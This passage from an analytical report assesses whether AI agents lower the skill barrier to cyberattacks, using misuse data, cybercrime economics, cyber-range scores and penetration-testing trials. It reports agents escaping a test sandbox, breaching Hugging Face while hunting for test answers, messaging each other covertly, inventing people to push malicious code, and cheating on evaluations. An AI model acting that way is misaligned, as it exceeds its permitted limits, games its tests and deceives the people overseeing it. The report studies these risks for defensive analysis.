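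Their evidence weakens the idea that AI simply multiplies traditional hacking skill. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak guide to risk. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers used. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let the agent run much of the operation.

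Access to an agent did not by itself distinguish higher-risk attackers from the rest. Claude Code appeared in 80% of the accounts, and people who used only agentic tools had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat interface. If an agent alone supplied the missing skill, the agent users should have scored higher. But many of them may have used the agent only to write code, much as they would have used a chatbot.

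There is less evidence for the claim about orchestration. Guru and colleagues classified attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which has no entry for orchestrating an autonomous attack. They therefore could not count how often it occurred or test whether it predicted risk across the 832 accounts, so the claim relies heavily on the espionage case. The score also measures how much an account should worry defenders, and the company designed it to be useful even when nobody knows whether an attack worked. A skilled attacker who gained a lot from AI but hid it well could score low or never appear in the data.

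Records of banned accounts also can't show how long orchestration takes to learn. Some of it is probably easier to learn than intrusion. People who use programming agents at work already get legal practice in setting goals, splitting up tasks and writing clear instructions, and far more people have done this than have ever broken into a network. RAND's test of Claude Code also suggests that simple tasks need little direction.

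Checking the agent's work is harder to learn this way, because recognising a false report of success requires some idea of what success looks like. A second agent can do some of the checking, though it may miss the same errors as the first. The outcome of some crimes also shows whether they worked, since an extortionist eventually finds out whether the victim pays. A beginner can learn from the outcome that an operation failed, but not which step went wrong, so it is a slow way to learn.

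Ready-made scaffolds remove much of the building work. Martin reports that on 24 November 2026 the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed lower costs for attackers largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap models. The writer of a framework does the difficult orchestration once, and every later user benefits, as script kiddies did from earlier attack tools. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers using models in live operations during the second half of their study. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, though they acknowledge better detection may explain some of the increase.

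A downloaded framework doesn't provide everything a skilled orchestrator would. The NCSC found that attacks run with these frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warned that later ones might be stealthier. People who use the same framework unchanged are also likely to leave similar traces, which defenders can learn to recognise. An expert can modify the framework to avoid this, but a beginner may not realise it needs changing.

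## The case that skill was not the main barrier

A criminal who cannot write malicious software or break into a network can pay someone who can. For this reason, people who hold the third view doubt that agents change much. If technical skill was already for sale, an agent only lowers the price of something few would-be criminals lacked. Proponents of this view think other things stop people from committing these crimes: they have no motive, no way to turn stolen data into money, no partners they trust, or too much fear of prison.

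### Skill for hire

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how this market grew. Hackers in the 1980s built their own tools. Later hackers sold tools that were so hard to use that a second business developed around helping the buyers. Sellers then found it more profitable to bundle the tool with the help and charge for the result, a model known as cybercrime as a service. An extortion attack may now involve several separate businesses.

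| Service | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access broker | A working way into an organisation's network | Find and reach the systems that matter |
| Ransomware rental | Software that encrypts the victim's files, usually for a share of the ransom | Get it onto the victim's machines and negotiate |
| Bulletproof hosting | Servers whose operator ignores complaints | Run the operation from them |
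| Money laundering | Money that is safe to spend, minus a fee | Obtain the money, and trust the launderer to hand it back |

Some of these services are cheap. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) cites an older study in which a thousand already infected computers in rich countries cost $100 to $180. Herley also mentions anecdotal reports that stolen bank logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. A price that low suggests that logins are plentiful and something else is scarce.

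The simplest criminal services leave the buyer almost nothing to do. A "booter", for example, floods a website with traffic for a fee until the site stops responding. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews with people who ran booters and on forum and chat records, states that customers who rent shared criminal infrastructure need "no technical skill whatsoever". Ransomware requires more of the renter. After a broker provides access to a victim's network, the renter must spread through it (lateral movement) before encrypting the files, or find a partner who can.

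How much an agent could add depends on how many motivated people cannot already do the technical work or buy it. If 90% of motivated people already could, and other barriers affected everyone equally, removing the skill barrier would raise the number of attackers by about 11%. If only 10% could, the number would rise tenfold. The share is presumably high for flooding a website and probably much lower for quiet theft from a well-defended company.

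The history of the market also shows that skill used to matter. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes how services cut the skill barrier to "near zero" and made mass crime possible. So the third view works best as a claim that the market removed the barrier for common crimes before agents arrived. It is weaker for crimes that no one sells a packaged service for.

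News coverage may hide how little skill common crimes need. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that reports describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, even routine ones, and argue that incentives encourage this.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, start from a puzzle. About two billion people were using the internet, many of them with weak or reused passwords, yet estimates suggested that attackers hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. The two Microsoft researchers answer that someone who attacks a whole population needs the attack to pay on average. In simplified notation, the expected profit is

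(1 − *b*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*G*ᵢ − *C*

where *b* is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the attack works on user *i*, *G*ᵢ is what the attacker gains from that user, and *C* is the cost of attacking everyone.

One of their examples is guessing passwords from the names of people's pets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker spends $5 researching each of 1,000 people, that the pet's name opens 2% of their bank accounts, and that the banks block 80% of the thefts. The attacker gets into 20 accounts and takes money from four. At $500 each, the thefts bring in $2,000, but the research cost $5,000. The technique works and needs little skill, but at these numbers the attacker loses money.

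Finding the right victims is a separate obstacle. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker must succeed once in 20 attempts to break even, he needs to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Few features distinguish targets that well.

After getting in, the attacker still has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. The mules often don't know they are helping a crime. Each one can make only one or two transfers before the bank intervenes. Herley therefore regards mule recruitment as the limit on password theft. A gang with 20 mules can empty at most about 40 accounts, whether it has stolen 1,000 passwords or 10,000.

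Cryptocurrency has loosened that limit since Herley wrote, because banks cannot reverse a ransom paid in it, but an extortionist still has to exchange the coins for ordinary money without being identified.

Boredom also limits the supply of criminal services. Collier and colleagues found that running these services is mostly dull work, much like ordinary system administration, with bugs to fix, accounts to keep and customers to answer. The work earns little status in hacker communities, and many suppliers burn out from boredom and close their services. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, far more people leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system.

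### What forum users do with AI

Forum records are one way to check whether AI has changed any of this. From the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels, Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 discussion threads that were started between November 2022 and December 2025 and matched AI-related search terms. They read 3,203 of these threads closely.

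Beginners in these threads often asked for "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety restrictions, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully. When people claiming to be the developers of one such product withdrew it, they admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Beginners got more from ready-made scripts. People who could already program found that AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary software. The most active use was in low-profit schemes that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

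In a further sample, which ran to 10 July 2026, forum users had widely adopted Claude for programming, though again mostly for generic parts of their projects. Newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful out of it. Users discussed agents mainly as a way to automate dull administration and bots. Some announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. This fits the third view well, since AI had helped them with the technical work but had not brought them an income. Hughes and colleagues conclude that programming "was not a rate limiting step" for criminal businesses.

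But their findings do not fully support that conclusion. If AI had not yet given beginners much skill, the forums cannot show what they would do with more. The unprofitable projects are more direct evidence, but they were software products, and a stolen database may be easier to sell than software. The study also did not count how many beginners AI had helped. The researchers tried using a language model to label threads in which someone described overcoming a barrier, but the labels were too unreliable to analyse quantitatively.

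The archive covers only forums that anyone can join, so it can miss closed groups and people who keep a good method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful techniques would normally have produced a visible trade in tools and guides. That is a reasonable test for techniques that are hard to learn, but it works less well for agents, because a product that follows plain instructions leaves little for a middleman to sell. In the study, for example, when people asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like humans, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. The data also end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026.

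### States that can pay for skill

Governments can hire skilled hackers legally, so they offer another test of what an operation needs besides skill. More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, according to *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022), an essay based on Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*. Yet relatively few carry out operations meant to disrupt or destroy, Smeets says in *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

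Smeets, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, lists five things a cyber force needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts people first, and includes not only programmers but also linguists, analysts who understand the target organisation, strategists, lawyers, and staff who register accounts and buy equipment. A force also needs somewhere to test its weapons. Before sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme with Stuxnet, the attackers (allegedly the United States and Israel, he writes) rebuilt the Iranian set-up using centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya. Even an ordinary campaign can be expensive. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

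Part of this burden falls only on states. Some countries bar their cyber command from operating in peacetime, which makes it hard to recruit, train and keep good people. Criminals don't need a parliamentary mandate or lawyers to approve their targets. Smeets's evidence therefore applies better to sabotage of physical equipment, which requires engineers and a test site, than to theft or extortion.

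To show that exploits are overrated, Smeets also quotes Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of America's National Security Agency. Joyce said attackers can get into large networks without secret software flaws because "persistence and focus will get you in". But an agent can persist cheaply, and it can also do some of the non-technical work on Smeets's list, such as translating documents, mapping networks and registering accounts.

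### Cheaper ordinary attacks

Jiwon Lim makes a related argument in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Lim writes that the urgent problem is that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible, and that defenders who prepare mainly for autonomous attacks may neglect this problem. Attackers use AI to research targets and write convincing phishing emails. Many have a valid password, so they don't have to defeat any software. Lim reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that weak control of accounts and logins contributed materially to almost 90% of the cases investigated by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

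These figures show that getting in often requires little technical skill. They are weaker evidence of how much skill the rest of an attack takes, since an intruder with a stolen password still has to find the valuable data and avoid being noticed.

Lim expects mid-level groups to gain the most from AI, because they can check what it produces but previously lacked the staff to work quickly. Beginners may pay $300 for a criminal AI tool and get code with errors they cannot recognise. Two ransomware families, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that came from the same AI-generated templates. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security argues instead that novices gain the most, since they start from nothing and AI attack tools are often ready to use. But rented services were ready to use before AI, so this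 argument does not show that AI lets novices commit crimes they could not commit before.

Some of the CSIS argument is now out of date. Lim called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and noted that Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from general release, but attackers can now use the free frameworks and cheap models that the NCSC described. The advice to prepare for ordinary attacks still makes sense, because agents can also use stolen passwords.

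### Agents can do the dull work too

If tedious work and poor returns hold cybercrime back, agents could matter a great deal even though skill was never scarce. Hughes and colleagues describe automating the "boring" logistics as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. An agent that handles customers' complaints and repairs servers would take over some of the tedious work that burns suppliers out. People who already run criminal services would benefit first, but their customers, including unskilled ones, would get cheaper and more reliable services.

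Lower costs can also make unprofitable attacks profitable. In the pet-name example, an agent that did the research for 50 cents a person would turn a $3,000 loss into a $1,500 profit. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, an attacker who needed one success in 20 could break even on one in 200. The telltale feature would then have to be only 50 times as common among good targets. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that most people never face attacks that take individual effort, because few people are worth that effort. As the cost of each attack falls, more people become worth attacking.

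Negotiation and fraud can also be automated. Smeets's main worry about AI is that extortionists can use it to read what they have stolen. A gang that stole gigabytes of a company's files in a language its members did not speak used to have little idea what the files contained. With AI, it can quickly find the documents the victim most wants to keep private and base its threats on them. Smeets acknowledges there is no hard evidence of this yet.

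North Korea's remote-work fraud is better documented. According to CSIS, its operators apply for technology jobs under false names, use AI to alter photographs and disguise their faces in video interviews, and use programming assistants to hold three or four jobs at once. The operators have state backing, so the case shows what AI can do for an established organisation but little about what it can do for lone beginners.

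Competition may limit the gains from using agents. Forum users reported falling income from spam websites as search engines began answering questions with AI, and some romance scammers said they were losing victims to chatbots. If agents let more people run the same scheme, each will probably earn less, though their victims may still lose more in total.

### Attackers who want damage

The economic argument applies poorly to attackers who aren't trying to make money. Florêncio and Herley say their model leaves out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and determined attackers who pursue one particular target. Herley writes that many attackers without a financial aim have achieved their goal once they gain access. His example is the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan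 thought himself lucky that they had not gone after his bank account, but Herley thinks they would have struggled to make any money from what they had.

Saboteurs do not need money mules or launderers, so an agent that reaches the right machine has completed nearly all of the attack. They could already buy crude damage through booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, so agents would help most with destroying data inside a particular organisation. Damaging industrial equipment is harder, because someone has to understand the process it controls. The argument that skill was not the main barrier is therefore most convincing for profit-seeking crime and least convincing for sabotage, where technical ability may be the only thing a motivated person still lacks.

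### What an agent leaves in place

An AI agent doesn't give its user a motive for crime, but it can reduce how strong the motive has to be, since an idle grudge may be enough for an evening's work but not for a year of study. Hacking forums supply some of the motive. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers value the company and identity of a hacking community as much as the knowledge, and a person using an agent alone doesn't get that company or identity.

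Agents also do little to make money laundering easier. An agent can write messages to recruit mules and can keep records of payments, but somebody has to own the account that receives the money and pass the bank's checks.

Agents can remove only some of the need for criminals to trust each other. Collier and colleagues describe buyers looking for sellers in "scam-ridden" communities, where a beginner with no reputation is an easy victim. Someone who gets an agent from an ordinary software company can avoid some of these dealings, which could matter to people without criminal contacts. But they still need a partner for anything the agent cannot do, above all moving money. Those who want a discount or a way round a ban may also have to return to the same markets, where Hughes and colleagues saw a growing number of swindlers selling fake access to Claude.

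Fear of arrest remains too, because the person who gave the instructions is still the one who goes to prison. Commercial AI services may even increase the risk, since police could use the companies' records to trace users, though a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no such record. It is hard to say how much this fear deters people. Burnout ends more criminal careers than the courts do, which suggests that arrests are rare, but this doesn't show how many people never start because they are afraid. Collier and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a greater risk of arrest can make hacking more exciting and draw some people in.

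## Can agents complete an intrusion without expert direction?

If an agent can complete an intrusion from a one-sentence goal, the person who typed it needs hardly any operational skill. Several research groups have tested this by giving an agent a network to attack and letting it work without intervening. Most of these tests still include some expert help, such as a way into the network, a list of steps or a guarantee that a route to the target exists.

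### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's 32-step range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Experts arranged the network's weaknesses into a chain. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI normally runs the leading models ten times each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The main score is the average number of steps completed for a given number of tokens, so partial progress counts. AISI also counts the runs that reach the end.

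The table combines AISI's results with those from two later publications. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models that anyone can download and run. The July scores come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
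|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (downloadable) | June 2026 | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (downloadable) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

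The best average rose from about 11 steps to 28.5 in roughly eight months. The success rates for complete runs are less certain because each is based on only ten runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals), so Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. The rise in average steps across successive models is much harder to explain as luck.

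The average also combines very different results. Mythos Preview's three complete runs in April account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. AISI notes that one cannot tell from a stall whether a model lacked the hacking skill for one particular step or the ability to plan and keep going over a long attack. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit. A run of that length with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

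AISI's shorter tasks, which each test a specific skill such as reverse engineering, have become too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert at least eight hours.

The Last Ones probably requires less skill at writing exploits than some real targets. Kimi K3 completed the range once. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it failed to use any of them to run code of its own choosing. The most capable models succeeded with 20 of the flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access.

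As of 25 November 2026, AISI had not published range scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 models on its blog. The NCSC described the newest result on 1 December, from a harder range with no planted flaw. Solving that range is more impressive than finishing The Last Ones, which is guaranteed to have a solution. However, some successes on AISI's tests may have come from shortcuts, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

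### Agents against professionals on a live network

A real network is larger and messier than a cyber range. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team also paid ten professional penetration testers $2,000 each for about ten hours and gave them accounts with a student's permissions. Most of the agents received the same instructions as the professionals. The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings.

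Participants earned points for each vulnerability based on its technical difficulty and severity, and they earned more for exploiting it than for confirming that it existed.

| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 35 of 35 | 65.0–90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
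| 8–10 | Three professionals | 15 of 16 | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 6 of 7 | 25.4–26.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing: Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance.

The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 came seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, however, it did about as well in CyAgent (45.9%) as in ARTEMIS (48.6%), so ARTEMIS seems to help mainly with long tasks on a large network. Security researchers designed ARTEMIS, which gave the agent some built-in expert direction. But they have published the code, so a beginner can use their work without understanding it.

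ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 an hour in the version that came second, compared with about $60 for a professional. Both versions also need someone to check their claims. The professionals were right in 69 of 71 submissions, while ARTEMIS was right in 15 of 22. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

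ARTEMIS worked through text commands and could not operate graphical interfaces properly. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool that runs in a web browser, but ARTEMIS reported only minor problems with it. Its reliance on text commands helped on an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to open, where both versions of ARTEMIS exploited a flaw that no professional found.

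Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. With enough help it found each one at least once, which suggested that it had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying out the attack. Giving such hints usually takes expertise, so this result supports the view that agents mainly make skilled people more capable.

Finding flaws is also only part of an intrusion. The best professionals tended to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The ranking is rough because it is based on ten professionals and two ARTEMIS runs. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is also weak evidence of what current agents can do.

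### What an expert's plan was worth

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) at the National Research Council of Canada varied how much expert direction an agent received. They tested lateral movement on an isolated Windows network, where the agent had to get from a machine the intruder already controlled to a protected file elsewhere. In some runs, an expert supplied an ordered list of tasks and a way to check each one. In others, the model wrote its own list. In fully autonomous runs, it received only the goal and had to explore the network before making a plan.

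The table gives the number of tasks completed in each model's best run. The harder attack required more moves between machines.

| Model | Simpler attack: expert's plan | Own plan | Full autonomy | Harder attack: expert's plan | Own plan | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
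| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

A model that writes its own plan also sets the number of tasks in it, so the fractions of tasks completed are not directly comparable. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks under full autonomy but never reached the file. Opus 4.5 reached the file with its own plan on the simpler attack. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, which its plan required, but found another way in.

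The expert's plan helped a great deal on the simpler attack. Three of the four models in the table completed every task with it, and Sonnet 4.5 needed only 17 minutes. Sonnet 4.5's autonomous run lasted more than three hours, used almost ten times as many tokens and failed. The plan was not enough on the harder attack, where no model completed more than six tasks and reaching the protected file was the eighth. Mamun and colleagues compare the agents to "junior cyber operators following explicit instructions".

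This experiment probably overstates how much an expert could add in a real attack. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the person who wrote the plans had already solved both scenarios by hand. The plans therefore outlined the solutions, which even an expert would not have when attacking an unfamiliar network.

The results may also understate what agents can now do alone. The longest run used about 1.25 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on AISI's range. The models also came from the generation that stalled about a third of the way through that range. If agents supply the missing skill, an expert's advice should make little difference. Such advice made a large difference to 2025 models in both the Canadian and Stanford tests, but nobody has published the same comparison for the models that now finish The Last Ones.

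### Where the agents got stuck

Lohrasbi and colleagues had five AI models read the logs of the best Canadian runs and judge the main obstacle in each. When the agents had the expert's plan for the simpler attack, they mostly had trouble with execution, such as writing commands correctly. When they made their own plans for the same attack, the judges named planning as the main obstacle for all four main models tested. On the harder attack, planning and recovery from failure were the main problems even when the expert supplied the plan.

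The most common planning fault was an unsupported assumption, such as that the password for one account would also work for another. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes searching for credentials and found none. It then continued as if it had them, tried an old password on a new machine, and never reached its goal.

Agents also kept trying after failures but learned little from them. Lohrasbi and colleagues counted a change of approach as meaningful adaptation only if the agent revised the assumption that had failed or looked for new evidence. On the simpler attack, the judges saw no meaningful adaptation in 5 of 20 judgements with the expert's plan, 15 of 20 with the model's own plan and all 20 under full autonomy. On the harder attack, they saw none in all 20 judgements even with the expert's plan. This lack of adaptation helps explain why retries raise success rates less than they would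 if each attempt were independent.

The system's checks did not reliably catch such mistakes. A copy of the acting model checked whether each task had succeeded. An outside AI judge rated the copy's explanations as less cautious when it marked a task as a success (0.70 out of 1) than when it marked one as a failure (0.92). Beginners who rely on these checks will therefore sometimes believe the agent has succeeded when it has not.

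The diagnoses are uncertain because AI judges made them and no human expert checked them. For 11 of the 23 main runs, fewer than four of the five judges agreed. The researchers chose the run that got furthest in each setting, so typical runs probably did worse.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products. The test computers were supposed to have no internet access. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found previously unknown flaws in an internal software service, and used the service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They then searched for the test's answers.

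One place the agents looked was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that the account owners had accidentally made public. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on the company's servers. By 12 July they had moved through its internal systems and gained the equivalent of administrator access to several groups of servers. They also copied some private data.

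Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

This is strong evidence of capability, because the agents chose the target, found a way in and decided what to do next, which people do for them in most tests. They did this on a real company's network, where nobody had planted a way in. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident implied the abilities AISI had measured on its ranges "do apply in real-world settings". It also wrote that the models had not needed the target's source code.

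A beginner could not simply have repeated the attack. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits. Many agents pooled their discoveries over several days and used a very large amount of computing. OpenAI's account does not give the number of other targets that agents tried and failed to enter, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

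The agents also misjudged what their goal required. Most already had the correct answers to their tasks, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found those answers. It did not, so the break-in could not improve their scores. A competent operator would have told them to stop. The same agents might have wasted less effort with a clearer goal, such as stealing a particular file.

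The agents were not discreet either. Their activity had already caused the internal software service to fail on 4 July, although OpenAI's staff did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signs and flagged the intrusion, SecurityBrief UK reports, but too late to keep the agents out. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

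Agents did less well later that month when their plans depended on deceiving people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with open internet access. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs. It also warned that several attempts had come close to succeeding and had failed because a person was alert.

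### Defenders, alarms and unclear goals

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so an agent can try one password after another or scan every machine repeatedly. On a monitored network, defenders could notice this behaviour and stop the attack. Mamun and colleagues note that their agents left traces that ordinary security products are designed to detect, and they suggest that future work measure how easily defenders would detect the agents.

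A range such as The Last Ones also gives the agent a definite end state and an intended route to it. A thief inside a real company's network may not know which files are valuable or whether any route leads to them. Hugging Face's network had no intended route, but the attackers were still looking for something specific.

Newer tests have removed some of these simplifications. UK AISI said in April and May 2026 that it planned ranges with active monitoring and incident response. Its assessment with CAISI, last updated in August, still listed the lack of defenders as a limitation, and its blog had no post about a defended range by late November. The hardened range from December removed the planted flaw, but success there does not show how an agent copes with staff who notice it and respond.

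A decisive experiment would use a copy of an ordinary organisation's network, with its usual monitoring and a response team that did not know when an attack was coming. The agent would start outside the network, with a goal that a beginner could write. In half the runs, an expert who had never seen the network could also advise the agent. The researchers would report every run, count a run as a success only if the agent achieved the goal before the defenders stopped it, and verify each success themselves.

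The researchers would need about 80 runs of each kind to reliably detect a difference between 60% success without the expert and 80% with one, so ten runs would be too few. At $85 a run, the tokens for all 160 runs would cost about $13,600, and the main expense would be the defenders' and experts' time. Operational skill would no longer be a barrier to attacking networks of that kind if agents often succeeded and the expert added little. Skill would still matter if they succeeded mainly with the expert's help, even though the agent did most of the work.

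## Do novices with agents perform like skilled people?

An agent's score when working alone doesn't show what a novice can achieve with it. The novice may do worse than the agent would alone, by interrupting it or believing a false report of success. The novice may also do better, by telling the agent to continue when it stops before finishing. No published trial appears to have tested this with a frontier agent and true novices. In the closest trial, people who already had some training used a weaker agent.

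### Penetration testers with and without an agent

In a controlled study published in November 2026, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and matched them in 20 pairs with similar backgrounds. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code, and the other worked without any language model. Each participant spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network, knowing only a starting address and which networks they were allowed to test. The network had an outer zone facing the internet and three internal zones that participants could reach only by breaking in further.

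Two security experts scored each proven finding on a scale from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 points (complete control of a system). The researchers also let the agent attack the network once with nobody directing it.

| | Without AI | With the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Best score | 158 | 135 | – |
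| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average number of systems with a finding | 2.55 | 5.70 | – |
| People with findings on internal systems | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | none found |
| People who acted outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | – |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both more findings and a higher score. More than three quarters of the difference in average score came from serious findings. But the experts rejected about a quarter of the findings that agent users submitted, compared with about a fifth of those from people without one.

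The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the best score with the agent was 135. The median score, however, was more than four times as high with the agent. Since both groups had the same mix of experience, this suggests that the agent mostly raised weaker performers rather than multiplying each user's skill. But one exceptional tester could account for the 158, and the eight-hour limit may have held back the strongest people in both groups.

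The agent most clearly helped people get into the internal network. Of those who got in, agent users had findings on an average of 7.77 systems and those without AI on 8.00. Only three people got in without AI, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the agent helped much after that point.

The unaided agent scored higher than the average person using it, but it kept working on one web application in the outer zone and gained no foothold on any internal machine. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents working together can get further than either alone. The agent ran alone only once, which is weak evidence for this. Seven of the 20 people using the agent also failed to get inside, so even if the agent were just as likely to succeed alone, a single run would fail 35% of the time. Twenty unaided runs would have been a fairer test, and a cheap one, since each participant's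 use of the model cost about $7.50.

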